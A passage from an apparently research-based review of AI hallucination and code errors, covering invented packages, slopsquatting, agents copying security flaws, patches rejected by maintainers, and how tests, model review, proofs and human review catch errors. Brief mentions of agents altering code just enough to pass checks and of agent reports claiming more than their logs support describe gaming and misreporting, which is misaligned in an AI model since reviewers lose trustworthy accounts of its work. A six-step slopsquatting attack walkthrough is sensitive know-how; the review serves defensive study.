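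These rates are high partly by design. For instance, half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The automatic checker agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of judgments about whether a source existed, but on only 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. If all the disagreements about support were checker errors in the same direction, the true rate could be about twelve points higher or lower. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support.

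The models that Fan and colleagues tested are also about a year old. Other error rates have fallen quickly, so current models would probably do better on HalluHard, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 don't show by how much.

Models of the same generation made far fewer errors on better-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers on topics widely covered on the web. The hallucination rate was around 1% even without web search. The usual checker for LongFact uses only short excerpts from search results, so it can accept a false claim that an excerpt appears to confirm, but the gap between 1% and 60% is too large for differences between checkers to explain. How much has been written about a subject probably matters more than which leading model is used.

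### Why the measured rates do not reach zero

Test designers tend to drop questions that models have learned to answer. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience, and Kelly and colleagues started with prompts that a model had already failed on. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but error rates on them can stay high while errors in ordinary use become rare.

*HalluWorld* includes a subset of the 12 hardest settings in a simulated grid world, on each of which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had an average rate of 15.5% on this subset, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 17.1% and 17.8% with reasoning switched on. A year of development did not remove this weakness, but the results are weak evidence of a general plateau. The researchers selected these settings because many of the tested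 models failed on them, which hides some of the progress those models had made elsewhere. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 0% in some of the settings to 37.5% in another, so its average is a poor guide to any one kind of task.

If a benchmark's questions stay the same as models improve, faults in the benchmark eventually outnumber the models' errors. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, but an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty, so a model that made no errors could still be marked wrong about 3% of the time. SimpleQA therefore can't be used to distinguish an excellent model from one that is good enough for safety-critical work.

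The number of questions in a test also limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a model answered 3,000 randomly chosen questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checked answers without an error, on questions drawn from the work the model will actually do.

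## How often is AI-written code wrong, and how much of that is hallucination?

AI-written code is wrong much more often than it contains something invented. In a 2026 test, models invented a software package in 2–3% of their replies to programming questions. By contrast, maintainers of three software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed automated tests. Invented packages, functions and parameters probably account for 1–14% of wrong programs, depending on how strictly one defines invention.

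### Invented packages

Invented packages are the easiest coding hallucinations to count because package names can be checked against a public registry. The baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who analyzed 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run.

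In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, and a language model had written the rest. The questions were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 199,840 replies.

Churilov collected the names of the packages that the replies imported or told the user to install. In November 2026, Churilov looked them up in the live registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as invented if neither method found it in either round, or if someone had registered it only after the model mentioned it.

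This check replaced an earlier one that used old lists and counted some correct imports as invented. For example, Python programs import the package PyYAML as `yaml`, so a module name can be correct without matching the package name. The new check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The last column below is calculated from the others and from the share of questions for which each model gave no usable code.

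| Model | Invented, of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Replies with an invention, of all replies | Of replies with usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

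GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per reply, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Among replies with code, its rate ranks in the middle.

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones. But the best of the five only matches the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. This agrees with Queen and Zou's conclusion that package hallucination has declined but not disappeared.

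The rate also depends on the questions. In answers to Stack Overflow questions, 2.3–3.1% of package mentions across the five models were invented, compared with 4.8–5.4% in answers to questions written by a language model. Churilov suggests that the model-written questions are less like the models' training data. If so, tests that use familiar questions understate how often models invent packages in new work.

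Small models still invent packages much more often than the leading models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented 48%. The leading models' rates are therefore not a reliable guide for developers who run a small model on their own computer.

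Churilov's figures probably overstate the rate for the best coding agents of late 2026. The models wrote single replies and had no tools to search a registry or run an install command. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting, the two Claude models ran without extended reasoning, and the test included none of the strongest models now available. However, the questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the measured rate.

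### How attackers use invented names

Slopsquatting exploits the fact that models tend to invent the same names repeatedly. The attack works as follows:

1. An attacker sends programming questions to one or more models and notes the packages they invent.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI or npm under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither registry reviews first uploads.
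3. A developer later asks a model a similar question.
4. The model's code refers to the same invented name.
5. The developer runs the install command, and the package manager downloads the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's computer.

Until an attacker registers the package name that the model invented, the install command fails and the developer notices the error. Once the name is registered, the command succeeds, so the mistake becomes harder to notice as well as more dangerous. Attackers have exploited human typing errors in the same way for more than a decade, but slopsquatting lets them collect likely names in advance by querying models. Churilov's full set of queries cost about $1,160.

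All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who published a package under one of them could reach users of several AI companies. These names make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of them differ by only one character from the name of a real package. Models may also pick up wrong names from shared sources, such as tutorials that refer to a package informally, or extend a real naming pattern too far. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, imported `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, next to the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

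An attacker can't register every such name. Only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` prefix can publish packages under it, and PyPI blocks some names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed Churilov's earlier, longer list and judged that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names and 12 of the JavaScript names.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. In about six months, someone registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. The test could only have detected a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and another was an empty placeholder reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others.

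Roughly 3 in 10,000 replies contain an invented package name that someone registers within six months, assuming these names appear in replies about as often as other invented names. That is a small risk for one developer, but a large company may generate millions of replies. The models also still suggest at least 23 names under which attackers previously published malware, although the registries have removed those packages.

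According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the packages that small local models hallucinated already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes, so a registry lookup alone would not flag them. Checks can still remove names missing from the registry, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes one that runs while the model is writing.

### Invented functions and parameters

Measurements of invented functions are older and less precise. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested six models on three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. One model passed a `punctuation_pattern` parameter to scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`, a real tool for counting words that has no such parameter.

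The paper's abstract reports hallucinations in 8.1–40% of responses, but the detailed results suggest that these are percentages of only the responses that crashed. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, 20.4% of GPT-4's programs crashed, and 36.6% of those crashes involved a library hallucination. That is 7.5% of all its programs. Since 54% were wrong, library hallucinations account for about 14% of the wrong ones.

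The same calculation for the three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3) and all three task sets gives 2–8% of all programs and 4–14% of wrong programs. These models are several generations old and wrote each program without running it.

Even these shares include errors that many programmers would not call inventions. Miranda-Pena and colleagues automatically counted four types of Python error, including type errors, which occur when a program passes the wrong kind of data to a real function. They then examined by hand 200 of these failures from each task set. Only 6–15% came from a plain conflict with a library's definitions. The largest group, 34–57%, came from the model's mistakes about how data or control moved through the program. In two of the three task sets, about a third of the apparent hallucinations came from requests that left the input or output unclear.

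If only the plain conflicts count as invention, the share falls to about 1% of wrong programs. This is a rough estimate because the hand-checked sample also included failures from a small open model.

### Security flaws

A program can work correctly for ordinary users and still let an attacker read private files. BaxBench, a security benchmark, tests whether the server code that models write for web applications works and whether known attacks succeed against it.

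*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a test on 28 of these tasks, with a model working on its own and in two agent set-ups. When the prompt didn't mention security, attacks succeeded against 22 (32%) of the 68 programs whose security tests finished. When the prompt included security reminders written to match the tests, attacks succeeded against 9 (15%) of 59. The samples are small, and a real developer rarely knows which attacks to mention. But the improvement suggests that many of these flaws are omissions, since the model could write safer code when reminded.

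Coding agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a missing check can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. For each pair, the researchers removed code from a place that had once contained such an error and asked an agent to write the missing code. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the error.

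All five agents did worse when the similar code was unsafe. The share of programs that compiled and avoided the error fell by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models have the problem too. A warning against copying bugs reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The effect was smaller when the agents did not need the existing code. In a second experiment, three agents wrote web applications in folders next to finished, unrelated applications. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points compared with having none, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

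These flaws are real defects but not hallucinations, because the copied code exists and runs, and the agent reproduces it accurately. The agents also usually had the relevant knowledge. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own unsafe programs, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time.

The C and C++ tasks can't show whether agents are less careful than people, because the researchers chose only places where the original code had been unsafe. Many other security figures have no human baseline. For example, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. Without a scan of comparable human-written files, that figure doesn't show whether AI made the code less secure.

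### Patches that pass their tests

Automated tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

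The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this 68% rate as the baseline, so an acceptance rate of 34% would count as half the human rate. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches were wrong, because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

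A narrower test of correctness gives a much lower figure. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were incorrect. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. METR found this in 1 of 27 problems in a small check of patches that had failed the tests.

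A patch can pass its tests and get a maintainer's approval without doing what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain on the main workload or made it slower. Nearly half the patches changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests never reached. If a patch brings no speedup, a description that promises one is false, even if the code contains nothing invented. Whether this counts as a code hallucination depends on whether the description is judged as part of the output.

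### Merged code and the human baseline

Agents now submit many pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. Several studies follow AI-written and human-written changes after merging, but their conclusions differ.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that repaired a specific merged pull request. They labeled a sample by hand, then used a language model to judge the rest. Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 AI pull requests (3.7%) needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

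*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects. AI-written and human-written lines were changed or removed at similar rates, but a larger share of the changes to AI-written lines were bug fixes. AI contributions also introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per changed line.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found large differences between products. Projects undid pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those written by people, but undid those from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, somewhat more often than human ones. AI pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a pattern associated with security flaws, such as a password written into the code.

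| Study | Code from | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Dec 2024–June 2025 | Pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025–May 2026 | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Kraishan | Dec 2024–July 2025 | Pull requests reverted within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
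| Kraishan | Dec 2024–July 2025 | Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |

The two security results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Kraishan searched for eight kinds of suspicious text and counted pull requests, while Xia and Miller used a more elaborate scanner and counted warnings per changed line. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit what it finds. The rates behind Kraishan's average also range widely, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were about eight times as long as those of most other agents.

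Two further studies give little reason to think that AI code causes extra repairs. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), bug fixes followed AI-labeled pull requests more often than other pull requests. But so did new features, and after adjusting for this general activity, the difference in bug fixes was only 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted changes from Claude Code 32% less often than human changes. Human bug fixes also came immediately after AI changes to the same file less often than the number of AI changes would predict.

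Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the same events. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 merged lines of code and analyzed them in 88 ways. Devin's lines changed sooner than human lines in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent. That fell to 3 when the analysis accounted for one change often affecting many lines in the same project.

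Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that the result on bug fixes depended on the automated method used to identify them. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller combined keyword rules with a language model, and their method agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 changes. Their result is therefore credible, but a different way of identifying bug fixes might not reproduce it.

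None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Developers may give agents simpler and better-specified work, which would make AI code look better. Some code labeled as human also contains AI suggestions, which would hide part of any difference. I think the evidence favors a higher rate of bug fixes for AI-written code, perhaps one and a half times the human rate in the projects studied. But that evidence mostly concerns agents from 2025 and early 2026, and the choice of agent and project may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

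Xia and Miller found that the share of changes a project merged without review best predicted how often its AI-written lines later had to change, relative to human-written ones. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a relative rate about 6% higher. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

### How much of the error is hallucination

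The errors in these studies fall into four broad kinds, though a single bug can belong to more than one.

| Kind of error | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The code passes a parameter that the function does not have | Yes |
| Misunderstood intent | The request mentions a "dataset", and the code expects a different data format from the one the user has | Usually not |
| Faulty logic | A change meant to speed up a program makes it slower | Not in the code, though the description may be false |
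| Omission | The code doesn't check whether data fits in the available memory | No |

The best available estimate, derived above from Miranda-Pena and colleagues' results, is that invention accounts for about 1% of wrong programs on a strict count and 4–14% on a broad count that includes confusion about data types. For small open models, the broad count reaches about 25%. All these figures come from tasks chosen because they require libraries, so models had more opportunities to invent something than they would in ordinary code that uses only a project's own functions.

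*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which models had to work out what an unfamiliar function does by trying inputs of their choice. Hallucination accounted for only 0.7% of the three strongest models' failures. Models failed mainly because they reasoned badly or tried too few inputs. Claude-4-Opus, for example, saw that the function returned "false" for "ABC" but still concluded that it returned "true" for any text with a capital letter.

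That conclusion is a false statement presented as true, but the researchers classed it as a reasoning error because the model had the correct evidence. If every false belief behind a bug counted as hallucination, the term would cover most faulty logic and no longer distinguish an invented package from an ordinary mistake.

Inventions probably make up a smaller share of errors in code from current agents than in code from the older models that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested, because agents now test more of their own work. Running the code exposes a call to a missing function, but usually not a misunderstood request or a missing security check. No figure above measures this share directly for the leading agents of late 2026.

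Hallucinations seem to be more common outside the code than in it, judging by Yang and colleagues' study of agents' reports on their work. An agent can write a program that contains no hallucinations and still describe it incorrectly.

### What would remain if models stopped inventing things

Of every 1,000 programs that GPT-4 wrote for BigCodeBench, 540 were wrong. On the broad count, about 75 of those failed because of a library hallucination. If all 75 had been correct, about 465 would still have been wrong.

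Removing a hallucination from a program doesn't necessarily make the program correct. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried to prevent invented functions by letting three small models make a library call only if it matched the documentation. On one task set, this cut the share of programs from IBM's Granite model that contained hallucinations from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. In one example, the restriction replaced an invented parameter in a plotting command with real ones, but the plot still wasn't the one the user had asked for.

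A model that never invented anything could still copy an unsafe function from another file, solve a different problem from the one the user meant, or break a feature that no test covers. It could also write code that works now but is harder to change later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found, across four benchmarks and four leading models, that agents failed follow-up tasks more often when they built on agent-written code than on human-written code. The researchers did not test whether human developers have the same difficulty.

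Eliminating false statements about the code as well would help engineers find the remaining bugs. An engineer who learns from an accurate report that the code was not tested with an empty file still has to fix the bug, but knows where to look.

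## How many of the errors do tests, proofs and reviewers catch?

Automatic checks catch most code that refers to something nonexistent, but far fewer of the programs that run but do the wrong thing. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote tests for their own faulty code, and the tests caught only about 14% of the faults.

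A third position in the debate about hallucination depends on these catch rates. Its supporters argue that a model doesn't have to be error-free if the system around it catches its errors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes this argument for formal verification, in which a small program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. A model may hallucinate while writing the proof, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with such a proof over code written by hand.

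### Why several checks can leave more errors than expected

The residual error is the share of outputs that still contain an error after every check. For three checks it is

residual error = error rate × share of errors that check 1 misses × share of those that check 2 also misses × share of those that check 3 also misses

Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, and three checks catch 90%, 80% and 70% of errors when used alone. If the checks fail independently, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls to 5% × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03%. If the strongest check catches every error the other two catch, they add nothing, and the share is 5% × 0.1, or 0.5%.

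Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 8% of the errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request and nobody wrote down what the user meant. Even if the checks fail independently on all other errors, the residual error is 0.4%.

| How the checks fail | Errors left per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Independently | 30 |
| 8% of errors invisible to all three, independently on the rest | 403 |
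| All on the same cases | 500 |

In the middle case, 400 of the 403 remaining errors are ones that none of the three checks can detect. Even a very good fourth check would remove at most three errors if it couldn't detect those 400 either. A weaker check that detects different kinds of errors would be more useful.

The formula also assumes that someone correctly repairs or discards every output that fails a check. An agent may instead change its code just enough to pass.

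### What each check can find

The table lists common checks in rough order of cost.

| Check | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and running the code | Missing packages, invented functions, crashes | Wrong results, errors in lines that did not run |
| Looking names up in a registry | Packages that do not exist | Real packages that are malicious or unsuitable |
| Type checks and static analysis | Data of the wrong kind, known unsafe patterns | Data of the right kind with the wrong meaning |
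| Tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs, or errors that the tests treat as correct |
| Review by a second model | Code that doesn't match the request, false comments | Mistakes that both models make |
| Formal verification | Any breach of the specification, on every input it covers | Mistakes in the specification, faults outside the proof |
| Human review | Misunderstood intent, unsuitable design | Errors in code that the reviewer doesn't read closely |

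Compiling code takes almost no effort and immediately catches many hallucinations. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with changes written by three models, then reran the projects' tests. Code that used undeclared names did not compile. But some wrong changes compiled and passed the tests, and in one category of failure the model had changed nothing. An unchanged program passes every test it passed before, so the tests catch this failure only if one of them covers the requested change.

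Type checks and static analysis examine code without running it, so they can find an invented parameter on a line that no test reaches. A type checker normally treats Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures as the same kind of number. It will reject code that mixes them up only if a programmer has anticipated the mistake and declared them as separate types.

### A detector for invented packages

A registry lookup can't stop slopsquatting once an attacker has registered the hallucinated name, so the detector in *Names Can Hurt* adds a second check. After confirming that a Python package exists on PyPI, it examines ten features, such as whether the package links to GitHub and how closely its name resembles that of a popular package. If the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and after two failed attempts a larger model takes over.

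The researchers tested this system on 300 requests, 105 of which they wrote to provoke hallucinations. In 76% of cases, the system ended with code that the detector accepted. Across all the logged runs, the detector raised 179 flags. Half were for names already on PyPI, including `fastyaml` and `fastvector`, which the researchers could not link to any established project.

But that half probably includes many false alarms. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 54 were for `PIL`, `faiss`, `skimage` and three similar names. These are correct import names for packages that are installed under other names, as `yaml` is for PyYAML and `PIL` is for Pillow. They are wrong only in an install command. The researchers did not audit the flags, so the study shows that registered names need a further check, but not how many are dangerous.

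The second check may also be easy to fool. A handwritten rule that used only the listed maintainers and the GitHub link did as well as the full classifier. An attacker could give a malicious package a convincing GitHub page, and the researchers did not test whether this would fool the detector.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with an expected one. It can miss a fault because the input doesn't trigger it, or because the expected result is wrong.

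Suppose a program should return the median of a list but returns the upper of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. Only a test on a list of even length can expose the fault. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the program returns 3 instead of 2.5. But a model that writes the test after reading the program may give 3 as the expected result, and the test will then pass.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, half of them from deliberately vague or otherwise flawed requests, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. About 59% of the faulty programs were easy to expose, because more than a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault. From the rest, the researchers kept the fault that was hardest to expose for each task and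 model, 6,066 in all.

Test suites written by a model triggered about a third of these hard faults but detected only 1–2% of them. When the tests triggered a fault, they usually accepted the wrong result. Hiding the faulty code and having the model work out the expected results from the task description raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Hamidi and colleagues selected suites to maximize each of three coverage measures, and detection rates were similarly low for all three. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a reasonable guide to bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but a poor one when they wrote tests from faulty code. So if the same model wrote the code and the tests, 98% coverage is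 weak evidence that the tests would catch bugs.

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much of the problem comes from showing the model the code. They used faulty programs that failed no more than half of a benchmark's own tests. A model wrote tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty code, as in ordinary use of a coding assistant, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

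The tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone caught 25%. If 5% of programs contained a fault of this kind, 4.3% of all programs would have an undetected fault with tests written after the code, and 3.75% with tests written from the description alone.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when it saw the code and verified its own work. Neither writing more tests nor instructions to reason step by step or verify the tests closed this gap. Developers can therefore catch some more faults with almost no extra effort by having the model write tests before the code, or in a separate session.

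Both experiments used small or older models and left out the easiest faults, so their catch rates understate what a leading agent would catch in ordinary work. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports a much higher rate for real bugs. Tests that a model wrote with relevant context from the project detected 20 of 29 historical bugs in Python projects, while the existing human-written tests detected 5. The comparison favors the model, because it wrote tests for the point at which a developer fixes a bug, whereas the human tests were for general use. But it suggests that a model can write effective tests when it is directed to the relevant code.

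### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can compare the code with the request, which a compiler can't do. This matters most for logic bugs, where software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

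Models miss a substantial share of the errors in their own work. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents they studied to review their own programs, the agents missed 30% of the security flaws they had copied. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge its own formal specifications, and the model approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones (26%).

Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so two reviews that each miss 26% of errors will probably miss more together than the 7% expected if they failed independently. In *Names Can Hurt*, the system passed 85 requests from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, and the larger model failed on 71 of them. The two models often invented the same packages, such as `pdfgenius` and `vectorcache`.

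That 84% failure rate overstates the correlation. The smaller model had already failed twice on each of the 85 requests, so they were unusually difficult. Some of the repeated failures may also have been false alarms about names like `PIL`, which any competent model would use. The researchers recommend a second model from a different family but did not test one.

A model from another company probably helps, but it isn't fully independent either. In Churilov's test, models from four developers invented many of the same package names. Looking up a name in the package registry is a better second check for such errors than using another model, because the lookup doesn't depend on training data.

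### What proofs have achieved

Formal verification covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones someone chose to test. Until recently, it took so much work that it was restricted to a few critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

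Models have made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a crash.

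The proofs contain about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and let some inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The proofs for the 123 libraries establish something different from the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. They show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. A library could meet this standard and still give wrong answers. The library proofs also assume that the processor and operating system behave like the mathematical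 models used in the proofs.

The project also verified existing libraries, so it shows that AI can write proofs but not how reliable AI-written code is. A better example for judging reliability is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

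*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in its code. But a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data could crash the part that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. The attack also exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run and that every Lean proof assumes works.

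### When the specification is wrong

Kleppmann's argument holds for proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones. But if a model's specification misstates what the program should do, the checker will accept a valid proof that the program does the wrong thing.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 would also accept position 3, so a faulty program that returns 3 could pass. The main theorem about lean-zip would likewise hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, so the project also needed proofs about the compression format.

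Agarwal and colleagues measured how often models write faithful specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, and the other leading models on 51–58%. The researchers ran each specification on known right and wrong answers, including answers for inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification with a mistake that none of these cases exposed would count as a success, so the true rates may be lower. However, newer models are now available.

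Wrong specifications are dangerous when they are too weak, or when they describe the faulty program instead of the user's request, because they can certify a faulty program. A specification that is merely too strict wastes time by rejecting correct programs.

Models write both kinds when they see faulty code, much as they write tests that expect its wrong results. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. A faithful specification would make the proof fail for each of the benchmark's 903 faulty programs, but some passed, and more elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. Having a model reason about the program in ordinary language was a better way to judge whether the code met the requirement. A formal proof can therefore be a worse check than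 an informal review if the model writes the specification.

Proofs can also miss errors when a model first translates the program into a formal language, because the translation may not match the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially returned the description in the appendix of the original paper on the method that Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

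Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but their evidence comes from other researchers. They make practical recommendations. Engineers can use a fixed, tested translator instead of a model, or run the program and its formal description on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Someone who knows what the program is for also has to read the specification.

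### Human reviewers

A human reviewer may know things that aren't in the code or the request, such as which unit a sensor reports or why a safety check exists. A person is also probably less likely than a second model to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Human review should therefore catch errors that the other checks miss.

But human judgments vary too. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, which shows that a patch's approval depends partly on who reviews it. The figure doesn't measure missed bugs, since some of the rejections may have been about style.

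A reviewer can also adopt the agent's mistakes by relying on its account of the work. Yang and colleagues found that agents often claim more than the records support. A reviewer who believes a report that all tests passed has not checked the work independently, and can avoid this by reading the log of the commands that actually ran.

Good automatic checks also make the reviewer's task more tedious. In the earlier example, if the first two checks fail independently, they reduce the errors in 100,000 outputs from 5,000 to 100. The reviewer then has 95,100 outputs to read, of which about one in 950 is wrong. At five minutes each, that is about 79 hours of reading for each error present, or about 113 hours for each error found if the reviewer catches 70% of them. Few organizations will pay for that much review on every change, and few people could stay attentive throughout.

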